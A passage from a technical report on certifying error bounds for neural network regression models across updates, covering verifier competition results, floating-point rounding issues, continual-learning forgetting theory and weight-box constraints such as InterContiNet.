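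It is better to build the error into the network. An extra connection carries the input to the output, and the verifier bounds $e(x)=f(x)-0.75x$ directly. Without splitting, linear bounds give $0 \le e(x) \le 0.5$ with either $\lambda=0$ or $\lambda=1$, which is too loose to prove the bound of 0.3. After a split at $x=1$, the error is $0.25x$ on the left and $0.5-0.25x$ on the right. Neither exceeds 0.25, so the bound holds with a margin of 0.05. The same method works for a curved reference with linear enclosures like those of Mathiesen and colleagues, though the resulting bounds are somewhat looser.

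The covering argument still applies with labelled points instead of a formula, but the verifier can bound the output around each point directly rather than use the steepness limit $L_f$. For example, if the true value at $x=1.5$ is 1.2, the verifier might prove that the output stays within 0.1 of 1.2 for inputs from 1.4 to 1.6. With $L_g = 1$, the true value also stays within 0.1 of 1.2 on that interval, so the error there is at most 0.2.

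### How hard exact answers are

Exact verification is slow in the worst case, and there are strong reasons to think no algorithm will change this. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so an efficient general method would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

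They also analyze the running time more precisely. A network with $d$ inputs, $n$ neurons in each hidden layer and $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer, can have on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear pieces. With five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, that is $10^{20}$ pieces. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, going through all the pieces is essentially the best possible general method. Having few inputs therefore makes the problem much easier, but only if the depth is limited. If the network can be arbitrarily deep, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with one input.

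Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that hard cases do not always depend on weights lining up exactly, so a small random change to the weights is not guaranteed to make them easy. The proof turns a logical formula with $m$ clauses into a one-hidden-layer network whose maximum determines how many clauses can be true at once. The gap between the "yes" and "no" cases grows in proportion to $m$, and so does the total effect of adding noise to every weight. If the noise is small enough (a standard deviation of about 0.0005 when the original weights are at most 1 in size), the gap is larger than this effect and the answer almost always stays the same. An exact verifier that was fast on average for every such noisy network would then solve the original hard problem. The theorem is about the worst starting networks, so it does not show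 whether trained ones are usually hard, and it assumes random noise, which an update is not.

### What current verifiers handle

An annual competition gives the best picture of what works in practice. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with 24 regular and 6 extended sets. α,β-CROWN won by deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

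Verifying the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs, has become much faster. It originally took seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

Most of the competition concerns classifiers. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, counts 13 benchmarks on the robustness of classifiers and only 4 on the robustness of regression. Several of the 2026 sets do involve numerical predictions, though, and the results on them are good:

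| Benchmark | Predicted quantity | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | database positions, query sizes, video bitrates | 33,000 to 37 million | 1–308 | 2 min | 194 of 194 |
| Collins RUL | remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400–800 | 6 min | 62 of 62 |
| LinearizeNN | control command for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 60 of 60 |
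| ml4acopf | operating settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22–402 | 10 min | 68 of 69 |
| cGAN | distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |

NN4Sys and LinearizeNN come closest to the error bounds that an operator would want. NN4Sys includes limits on prediction error, each stated as an input interval paired with an output interval. LinearizeNN tests whether a controller stays within a margin of a linear reference. Its designers added a connection from input to output so that this could be checked, as in the example above. "Decided" results include refutations, 17 for Collins and 12 for cGAN.

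The size of the input region matters as much as the number of parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network in the competition, which has 138 million parameters, but each property covers only small changes to a single photograph. In the Collins robustness problems, between 2 and 16 of the several hundred inputs vary. The cersyve benchmark covers the whole state space of a control task, as a bound for every operating condition must. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and three tools decided all 12 of its problems. An operator can reasonably expect a proof over the full operating range for a modest network with a handful of inputs, but probably not for one with hundreds of freely varying inputs.

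Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN with a single case, gave at least one answer in the regular track that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which estimates output limits by sampling and searching, reported all 59 true LinearizeNN properties as proved, although its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that another program can check; Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, a verifier's "proved" alone is not a certificate in the sense used in this report, and running a second, independent verifier is a sensible precaution.

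### Rounding

A correct proof may still describe a slightly different function from the one the computer runs, because verifiers usually reason about exact arithmetic, while deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used the resulting rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier.

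More careful arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't fully solve the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations also matters. In double precision, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ can give 0, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built classifiers whose behaviour depends on such details, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this. Those networks were deliberate attacks, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as extreme, but a regression program can also differ from the computation covered by the proof.

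The competition results appear to contain a mild case. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT, another verifier, each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property has both a proof and a counterexample, yet no tool lost points. The rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the property only to within a tolerance of 0.0001. Rounding is much less likely to break a bound proved with a comfortable margin. In the example, it would have to add more than 0.05 to the error before the limit of 0.3 failed. The operator still has to show that rounding can't add that much, whatever precision and order of operations the deployed program might use.

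### What to save for later updates

The first proof is usually the most expensive one, and its intermediate results are worth keeping. In the experiments of Wei and Liu, computing output limits for repeatedly split regions took up to 99.4% of the verification time. A useful record contains:

- the exact weights, the property, the reference and the arithmetic of the deployed program;
- the interval for every neuron on every final piece, along with the slopes of any lines used;
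- the list of splits, including which neurons are on or off in each piece;
- the margin between the proved error and the tolerance on each piece.

For the example, the record would include the verifier's split of [0, 2] at 1, the maximum outputs of the first and second neurons (2 and 1), and the proved error of 0.25 against a tolerance of 0.3. This is enough to judge some updates without running the verifier again. If training changes only the second neuron's output weight, from −0.5 to −0.46, the network's output can move by at most $0.04 \times 1$, which is less than the margin of 0.05, so the bound still holds. The first neuron's output can reach 2, so its output weight can safely change by at most 0.025 before a new check is needed. Larger updates can still reuse the splits. The same interval arithmetic can also run over ranges of weights instead of ranges of inputs, so a single proof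 can cover many possible updates.

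## What theory guarantees about forgetting in regression

The saved record of a first proof helps only once the new weights are known. It would be more useful to bound forgetting before training starts, from the data alone. This is possible for linear regression, because one can calculate exactly how training on new data changes old predictions. The results show which update schedules are risky, but they rarely give a usable numerical error bound for a trained neural network.

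### Each update is a projection

A linear model predicts $f(x)=w\cdot x$, with one weight per input. A task is a batch of examples, with the inputs in the rows of a matrix $X_m$ and the answers in a vector $y_m$. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a model that fits one task after another exactly, with no access to the other tasks. They assume that:

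- one weight vector $w^*$ gives the right answer on every example of every task, so the labels have no noise and the truth never changes;
- each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so many weight vectors fit it;
- the data matrices and $w^*$ have size at most 1, which only sets the scale.

The one-weight network from the first section violates the first assumption, because no single weight maps input 1 to 1 and input 2 to 2.6.

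The slope of the squared error is proportional to $X_m^\top(X_m w-y_m)$, a combination of the task's own input vectors. Training therefore never moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to all those inputs, and it ends at the nearest point that fits the task:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X_t^{+}\,(y_t - X_t w_{t-1}).$$

Here $X_t$ and $y_t$ belong to the task fitted at step $t$, and the pseudo-inverse $X_t^{+}$ converts the errors into the smallest weight change that removes them. Since $y_t = X_t w^*$, subtracting $w^*$ from both sides gives

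$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^*), \qquad P_t = I - X_t^{+}X_t.$$

$P_t$ is a projection. It deletes the part of the weight error $w_{t-1}-w^*$ that lies along the new inputs and leaves the rest alone.

A projection never lengthens a vector, so updates never move the weights further from $w^*$. If the first version's weights lie within $\rho$ of $w^*$, every later version therefore has an error of at most $\rho\|x\|$ at every input $x$. But $w^*$ is unknown, and without evidence that $\rho$ is small, this bound is no better than the one for a model with all its weights at zero. The model can also forget while staying within the bound, because the weight error can turn toward old inputs as it shrinks.

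### Two tasks in two dimensions

Suppose the true answer is the sum of two inputs, so $w^*=(1,1)$. The first task has one example, with input (1, 0) and answer 1. Starting from zero, training reaches the weights (1, 0). The second task has input (0.6, 0.8) and answer 1.4. The model predicts 0.6, which is 0.8 too low, so training adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and reaches (1.48, 0.64). The model fits the second example exactly, but its prediction for the first has risen from 1 to 1.48.

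The two inputs are 53° apart. For any second input of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to the first, the error on the first example becomes $\sin\theta\cos\theta$, which is largest at 45°. The error is zero at 0°, where the second example repeats the first, and at 90°, where the second example involves only the weight that the first doesn't use.

If the model keeps alternating between the tasks, each further fit multiplies the length of the weight error by $\cos\theta$. After $n$ rounds, the error on the first example is $\sin\theta\cos^{2n-1}\theta$:

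| Angle between tasks | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.130 |
| 45° | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| 80° | 0.171 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |

Similar tasks do little damage at first, but repetition hardly repairs it.

Tasks with many examples have several such angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one task's inputs and any direction in the other's, and each later one is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. Evron and colleagues prove that training on a second task causes no forgetting of the first, whatever the target values are, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°.

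### Worst orders, cycles and random orders

Gradual change in the inputs can cause much more forgetting than a sudden jump. Suppose the inputs turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 90 steps of 1°, while the true rule stays the same. Jumping straight from the first input to the last would do no harm, because they are at right angles. On the gradual path, each fit turns the weight error by 1° and multiplies its length by $\cos 1°$. By the end, the error still has 98.6% of its original length and points along the first input, so the model predicts 1.99 for (1, 0) when the correct answer is 1.

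An operator who watched only the incoming data would not notice the forgetting, because after the first task the model's error on each new example, measured before training on it, never exceeds 0.018.

Evron and colleagues use the same effect in more dimensions. They measure forgetting as the total squared error on each task, averaged over the tasks fitted so far. Under their scaling, its maximum is 1. In their construction, consecutive tasks are similar, but most tasks lie near the first and almost perpendicular to the last. After $k$ such tasks, each seen once, forgetting is within order $1/\sqrt{k}$ of this maximum.

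Repetition rules this out. If $T \ge 3$ tasks recur in a fixed cycle, the worst-case forgetting after $k$ fits, once the model has completed more than $T$ cycles, lies between

$$\frac{T^2}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{24e} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{T^2}{k}\cdot\min\Big(\sqrt{k},\ \frac{d-r_{\max}}{2}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights, $r_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent examples in any task, and $e\approx 2.718$. If each fit instead uses a task drawn at random, the expected forgetting is at most $9(d-r_{\text{avg}})/k$, where $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average number of independent examples per task. This no longer depends on the number of tasks, but it grows with the number of weights, which is a serious drawback for large models.

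### Faster rates for random orders

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed the dependence on the number of weights in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They show that fitting a whole task amounts to one step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method that takes each step on a randomly chosen part of the data. The step reduces a function equal to half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution set. The slope of that function is the vector from the nearest solution to the current weights, so subtracting it moves the weights exactly to the nearest solution.

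By the Pythagorean theorem, each fit reduces the squared length of the weight error by at least the task's total squared error just before the fit. These reductions can't add up to more than $\|w^*\|^2$, so over $k$ fits the average error on incoming tasks is at most $\|w^*\|^2/k$. Under a random order, the incoming task is a fair sample of all tasks, so the same limit applies to the average error on all of them. It is much harder to show that the last model, which is the one in use, is no worse than the average model along the way.

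Evron and colleagues proved in 2025 that forgetting falls at least as fast as $1/k^{1/4}$. They also proved that forgetting vanishes in long, randomly ordered sequences, even when each task appears only once.

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, added a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2$ to each fit. With a well-chosen fixed $\lambda$, the average loss on all tasks falls at a rate of $(\ln k)/k$, and increasing $\lambda$ from task to task improves the rate to $1/k$. Stopping each fit after a limited number of gradient steps works equally well. No method can beat order $1/k$ in the worst case. The paper left open whether the penalty was needed to reach that rate.

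*How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) proved the $1/k$ rate for a method that Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937. The method solves a system of equations by repeatedly moving to the nearest solution of one equation. When the equations are selected at random, this is the same projection as above. The AI model Gemini Deep Think found a link to operator theory, and ChatGPT Pro completed the proof. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) then gave a simpler argument and an explicit bound. Measured as half the squared error, forgetting is at most $10R^2\|w^*\|^2/k$, where $R$ is the size of the largest data matrix.

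The table below shows the number of fits after which each of these results guarantees an expected total squared error of at most 0.01 per task. The counts are for $R = \|w^*\| = 1$ and, where the dimension matters, 100 more weights than independent examples per task.

| Result | Order | Penalty | Average over | Fits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | cycle of 12 tasks | none | tasks seen | 720,000 |
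| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | random | none | tasks seen | 90,000 |
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | random | none | tasks seen | about a trillion, for any number of weights |
| Levinstein and colleagues | random | fixed | all tasks | about 9,100 |
| Levinstein and colleagues | random | increasing | all tasks | about 4,000 |
| Schliserman and Koren | random | none | tasks seen | 2,000 |

Even the best of these guarantees requires 2,000 updates, which would take more than 160 years for a model updated once a month. They describe the worst case, though, and actual forgetting may be far lower.

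A random order isn't always best. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) show in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* that, for tasks with a single example each, a fixed cycle is faster when the inputs are nearly perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular, one cycle fits every task. Placing very different tasks next to each other can fail to remedy gradual drift. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) constructs a set of tasks for which, with this ordering, the average loss is still close to 1/8 after the model has visited them all.

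### Noisy labels and differing truths

All these rates assume noiseless labels and a shared exact solution. With noise, a model that fits each task exactly also fits that task's noise. In *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) analyse this case for random, independent inputs, measuring the squared distance between the learned and true weights. Without an L2 penalty, that distance converges to $d\,v_z/(d-n-1)$ as more tasks are learned, where $d$ is the number of weights, $v_z$ the noise variance and $n$ the number of examples per task. With 50 weights and 30 examples per task, this limit is about 2.6 times the noise variance.

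A strong enough penalty on weight changes does lower it. The best fixed strength grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks $T$, as $T/\ln T$. The result also covers tasks with different true weights that vary independently around a common average. In that case, any strength set without regard to the number of tasks eventually makes the model worse as tasks accumulate. The practical recipe is to tune the penalty on a short run and scale it up, so a strength that works best for 10 tasks becomes 100 times larger for 1,000. In tests on a small neural network, which learned noisy yes-or-no labels for digit images by minimising squared error, the best strength grew as predicted, but the formula did not give its exact value.

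In the noiseless linear case, a more selective penalty can prevent forgetting entirely by recording every direction that earlier data used and keeping the weights from changing along those directions. Levinstein and colleagues point out that this can require storing on the order of $d^2$ numbers for a model with $d$ weights, or about a trillion numbers for a million weights.

### What carries over to neural networks

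Near its starting weights $\theta_0$, a network's output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\nabla f$ lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. This is a linear model in which the slopes play the part of the inputs. In an extremely wide network, training moves each weight so little that the slopes stay almost fixed. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, regime. The projection argument then applies to regression with squared error, with one dimension per network weight.

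*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this regime to analyse a method that allows only weight changes perpendicular to the gradients of the network's output at old examples. In the linear approximation, these changes leave the old predictions unchanged, provided the operator stores all the old gradients. In real networks the gradients drift during training, and the paper finds that this weakens the protection when the network isn't heavily overparameterised.

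*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested how wide a network must be for near-linear behavior to reduce forgetting, by training wider and wider networks on a sequence of tasks. Forgetting fell as a shallow network approached the near-linear regime, but the results suggest that architectures used in practice are not wide enough to benefit. Training to high accuracy increased forgetting, which the paper attributes to the networks being outside that regime. The tests measured accuracy, so they concern classifiers. To get a real bound for regression from the linear formula, an operator would also need a proven limit on the curvature the formula leaves out, for the actual network and update.

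*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes regression and classification without assuming that the network is nearly linear. It studies networks in which multiplying all weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor, as in ReLU networks without added constants. With a very weak penalty on weight changes, learning a task still projects the weights onto the set of solutions to that task, but this set may be curved or in several pieces. For instance, if a network computes $w_1w_2x$ and must output 1 at $x=1$, its solutions form two separate curves, and the nearest one may contain no solution to the other tasks. Forgetting can then be catastrophic with only four weights and two tasks. The remaining guarantee applies if training starts close enough to a shared solution, and an operator has no obvious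 way to confirm this.

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, give explicit forgetting bounds for a network with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation function. For learning $k$ tasks with $d$ inputs without forgetting, the theorem requires about $d^2k$ examples per task and a width of at least about $d^8k^4$. With ten inputs and ten tasks, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 1,000 examples per task and a trillion hidden neurons. The theorem is for clustered data with two labels, so it does not directly apply to regression. In the experiments, more examples in the later tasks reduced forgetting of the first.

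### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory takes a different route and needs no shared solution. It treats the trained weights as a random draw from a distribution $Q$ and compares $Q$ with a distribution $P$ chosen before seeing the data. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard form states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{true loss}] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{training loss}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}},$$

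where $n$ is the number of examples and KL measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. With 10,000 examples, a KL of 500 and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.16. A training loss of 0.02 would then guarantee a true loss of at most 0.18.

*Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Friedman and Meir, 2024) extends this approach to the loss on earlier tasks after training on later ones. The bounds apply to new test data and hold for any model and any distribution of tasks. Friedman and Meir also derive a training algorithm from the bounds and report that the bounds are tight on several problems.

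This result is the closest here to a usable number for a neural network. However, the number applies to an average over random draws of the weights, while an operator deploys one particular set. It also bounds the mean loss, so for regression it has the same problem with unbounded errors and clipping as before.

### Planning a series of updates

The theory is still useful for scheduling. The riskiest plan is a single pass through slowly changing conditions. Samuel and Ahmed's car data, which arrived in order of rising drag, came close to this. If someone can choose the order, a random one is a sensible default. Evron and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that trains in one country at a time, and its makers could randomize the order of the countries. A grid operator can't reorder the seasons but can reuse stored examples from earlier ones. According to Karpel and colleagues,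 finishing on the most typical task also helps.

When labels are noisy, as in most real regression, the penalty on weight changes should grow with the number of planned updates. This advice assumes the true answers vary around a stable average. If they drift steadily in one direction, a strong penalty keeps the model out of date.

These results do not replace a check of the updated network. If the average error over 2,000 fits is 0.01, 20 tasks could still have the largest possible error, and the random-order theorems limit only the expected value of that average. These theorems also apply only to the training examples, whereas a bound over a region must cover the inputs between them. In the drift example, the model fitted every new task exactly, yet a single evaluation at (1, 0) would have revealed an error of 0.99. An operator who wants a stronger guarantee in advance has to restrict the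 weights.

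## Fixing in advance which weights an update may use

An operator can prove the old bound for a whole region of weights instead of a single setting. Any training method can then update the model on any data, as long as software moves the weights back into the region whenever they leave it. The bound holds for the updated model without a new proof, but it does not guarantee that the model fits the new data. For example, if the region contained only the current weights, the bound would hold but the model could not learn.

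The usual region is a weight box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Software moves an update back into the box by clamping, which sets any weight above its upper limit to that limit and any weight below its lower limit to the lower limit. Clamping takes almost no computing because it can treat each weight separately.

### A box for two weights

The two-neuron example network computes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, with output weights $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$. Suppose the old data contain an example with input 2 and answer 1.4, and the operator has promised an error of at most 0.25 on it. At that input, the neurons output 2 and 1, so the prediction is $2a+b=1.5$. If each output weight may move by up to $r$, the prediction stays within $3r$ of 1.5.

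When the output lies in an interval $[l,u]$ and the label is $y$, the squared error is at most

$$\max\big((l-y)^2,\ (u-y)^2\big),$$

because it grows with distance from $y$ in both directions. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, use this formula for regression. In the example, the upper end is further from the label, at a distance of $0.1+3r$. A limit of 0.25 therefore allows $r=0.05$, and the box is $0.95 \le a \le 1.05$ and $-0.55 \le b \le -0.45$.

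Now a new example arrives, with input 2.5 and answer 2.1. The network predicts 1.75. Training on it would set $a=1.08$ and $b=-0.40$, which fit the new example exactly but raise the error on the old one to 0.36. Clamping changes these values to $a=1.05$ and $b=-0.45$. The error on the old example is then 0.25, just within the limit, and the error on the new one is 0.15, down from 0.35.

Checking each weight separately would not be enough. Raising $a$ alone to 1.075 or $b$ alone to −0.35 is safe, but doing both gives a prediction of 1.80 and an error of 0.40. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models. It certifies families of weight edits in which every combination leaves the model's predictions unchanged on a declared list of inputs.

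A box leaves out many safe weights. In the example, the old limit holds whenever $1.15 \le 2a+b \le 1.65$, which describes an infinite diagonal strip. The weights $a=0$ and $b=1.4$ would fit both examples exactly, but they are far outside the box. A box centred on the current weights also leaves out safe weights that an off-centre box could include. The network already predicts too much at input 2, so both weights could fall by about 0.117 before its prediction there was 0.25 too low.

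Other shapes can follow the strip more closely. If only the last layer changes, each old example gives two linear inequalities in the weights, and standard optimisation software can find the nearest point that satisfies them all. The operator must store the last layer's inputs for every example, whereas a box takes two numbers per weight. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) describes a method for control policies that stores recent candidate updates, each with a safety evaluation, and projects new updates onto a convex set built from them. Those evaluations cover a finite number of weight settings, so a guarantee for the settings in between needs further assumptions.

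### Intervals over weights

In a full network, the weights of a layer and the values entering it can both vary. Suppose each weight lies within $R$ of its central value in the matrix $W$, and each incoming value lies within $s$ of its central value in $v$. With a fixed constant $c$, the layer's outputs lie within

$$Wv + c \;\pm\; \big(|W|\,s + R\,|v| + R\,s\big).$$

The term $|W|s$ comes from ordinary interval propagation over the inputs, and the other two terms account for the weights. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, such a pass takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass.

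In the example, each neuron also has an input weight of 1. If those two weights may also move by up to 0.05, the neurons' outputs at input 2 become $2 \pm 0.1$ and $1 \pm 0.1$. The formula then gives a radius of $0.15+0.15+0.01=0.31$, about twice the earlier 0.15, and the error could reach 0.41. To restore the limit of 0.25, all four weights would have to stay within about 0.025 of their current values.

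The effect builds up with depth because uncertainty in an early layer passes through every later one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in sufficiently deep networks, the early layers will be effectively frozen and most of the room for weight changes will be in the last layers.

Wide layers have a similar problem. Suppose a last layer has 500 neurons that each output 1, and the error can grow by 0.15 before it exceeds the bound. Each weight may then move by only 0.0003. The limit is this small because an update could move all 500 weights in the same direction. If the directions were random, the prediction would typically change by about 0.007, less than 5% of the 0.15 allowed. A model inside a box therefore usually performs much better than its guarantee.

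So far the box protects one listed example. To protect a region of inputs, the verifier must also let the input vary. The first proof for the example network, over inputs from 0 to 2, left a margin of 0.05. With the recorded maximum neuron outputs of 2 and 1, a simple calculation allows each output weight to move by up to $0.05/3$, or about 0.017. Keeping the formulas in $x$ on each piece shows that the largest error occurs at $x=1$, where the second neuron outputs zero. Each weight can then move by up to 0.05, so the box above also preserves this bound. The continual learning experiments described below certify averages over listed examples, not bounds over regions.

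### Room for several tasks

Suppose the operator also promises an error of at most 0.25 on the new example. Around the clamped weights, the prediction for it is $1.95 \pm 4r$, so $r$ can be 0.025. Both promises hold where the two boxes overlap:

| | Lower limit for $a$ | Upper limit for $a$ | Lower limit for $b$ | Upper limit for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old example | 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.55 | −0.45 |
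| New example | 1.025 | 1.075 | −0.475 | −0.425 |
| Both | 1.025 | 1.05 | −0.475 | −0.45 |

After one update, the sides of the box are a quarter of their original length. The current weights are in the corner where both are at their maximum, so the next update can lower either weight but can't raise either one.

The overlap can't be empty if each new box contains the current weights and those weights already lie in all the old boxes. A problem arises earlier, when the clamped model's error on the new example exceeds the limit set for it. If that limit were 0.10, the clamped error of 0.15 would exceed it, and no box for that example could include the current weights.

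The boxes are worth storing separately. If the operator later retires the old bound because the true answers have changed, they can drop the old box, and the limits in the middle row apply again. A method that stores only the overlap can't recover these wider limits.

### Nested boxes

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* introduced weight boxes to continual learning with a method called InterContiNet, in which each new box lies entirely inside the previous one. The paper notes that finding the overlap of boxes is easy, whereas finding the overlap of regions of arbitrary shape is NP-hard.

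Each weight has a centre and a radius. If the old ones are $W^*$ and $\varepsilon^*$, the new centre is

$$W = W^* + \tanh(\mu)\,\varepsilon^*,$$

and training adjusts $\mu$ instead of $W$. Since $\tanh(\mu)$ always lies between −1 and 1, the centre can't leave the old box, and no clamping is needed. Training on a task has two phases. The method first trains the centres with the ordinary loss. It then fixes them, makes each radius as large as the old box allows, and shrinks the radii until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the training accuracy.

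The guarantee rests on a worst-case loss. For a classifier, this is the loss when the score for the correct label takes its lowest possible value and all other scores take their highest. The paper proves that the result is at least as large as the loss under any weights in the box. Because a later box $\Theta_j$ lies inside an earlier box $\Theta_k$,

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta_j} \ell(T_k,\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta\in\Theta_k} \ell(T_k,\theta),$$

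so the worst possible loss on an old task $T_k$ can't rise. (The theorem prints this inequality the other way round, but its proof supports the direction shown here.)

The same argument works for regression with the squared-error formula above. The paper's appendix states a regression version, in which each example has its own box of weights that keep its absolute error below $\varepsilon$, and any weights in the overlap of these boxes satisfy all the limits. The paper didn't test this version.

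Averaging the worst-case errors of individual examples makes the bound looser, because one example may have its largest error when a weight is high and another when the same weight is low. The average counts both errors in full, although no single model can make both.

The experiments trained classifiers on five tasks in sequence. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on all five tasks after training on the last one. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes to the old model's outputs on the new inputs.

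| Data and setting | Plain training | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, task known | 96.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Digits, task unknown, 2 shared labels | 64.6 | 76.9 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 99.0 |
| Digits, task unknown, 10 labels | 19.0 | 18.9 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |
| Photographs, task known | 64.7 | 67.3 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
| Photographs, task unknown, 2 shared labels | 69.2 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 90.5 |
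| Photographs, task unknown, 10 labels | 15.6 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 19.1 | 82.7 |

InterContiNet's results for digits are respectable, with guarantees of 80% or 90% of the training accuracy. Its guarantees for photographs are almost useless, because it had to guarantee only a tenth of the training accuracy. That is at most 10%, whereas guessing between two labels gives 50%.

Tests on clothing images show that measured accuracy can far exceed the guarantee. With a required fraction of 95%, a model that reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task was guaranteed to stay above about 90.5% on that task. With a required fraction of 5%, first-task accuracy stayed above 90% in practice, although nothing prevented later training from destroying it.

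InterContiNet also can't use batch normalization, a common component that rescales values with running statistics, because nobody can bound those statistics in advance. Its search for the radii can also be unstable. The learning rates chosen for the radii ranged from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take as a sign of loose intervals.

In *HINT*, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) tried to make the intervals easier to train. They give each task a short list of numbers, each with an interval around it, and a second network, called a hypernetwork, turns those intervals into a weight box for the main network. With the task known, accuracy on the photographs rose from 72.6% to 90.9%, though the higher figure comes from using separate weights for each task. With one set of weights for all tasks and two shared labels, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.0%. On a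 harder set of photographs with 100 labels, a single set of weights reached only about 15%.

HINT also weakens the guarantee. Training on a later task changes the hypernetwork, which can move the boxes it produced for earlier tasks. A penalty discourages this movement but, like the penalty in EWC, sets no limit on it. Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only while this penalty remains effective, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the method as not strictly sound.

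### Searching for a large and useful box

InterContiNet shrinks a box until it is safe, which may leave a much smaller one than necessary. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for the largest safe region. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region of weights that contains the current ones and in which every setting keeps the expected score below a limit $\delta$. Finding the largest such region of any shape is intractable, so they search over boxes $T$:

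$$\max_T\ |T| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_{\mathrm{IBP}}(T,x_i,y_i)\le\delta.$$

Here $|T|$ measures the size of the box, and $\phi_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the worst score on an example that interval propagation allows for any weights in it. For regression, the score could be the worst squared error. The search combines the goal and the limit in one function, called a Lagrangian:

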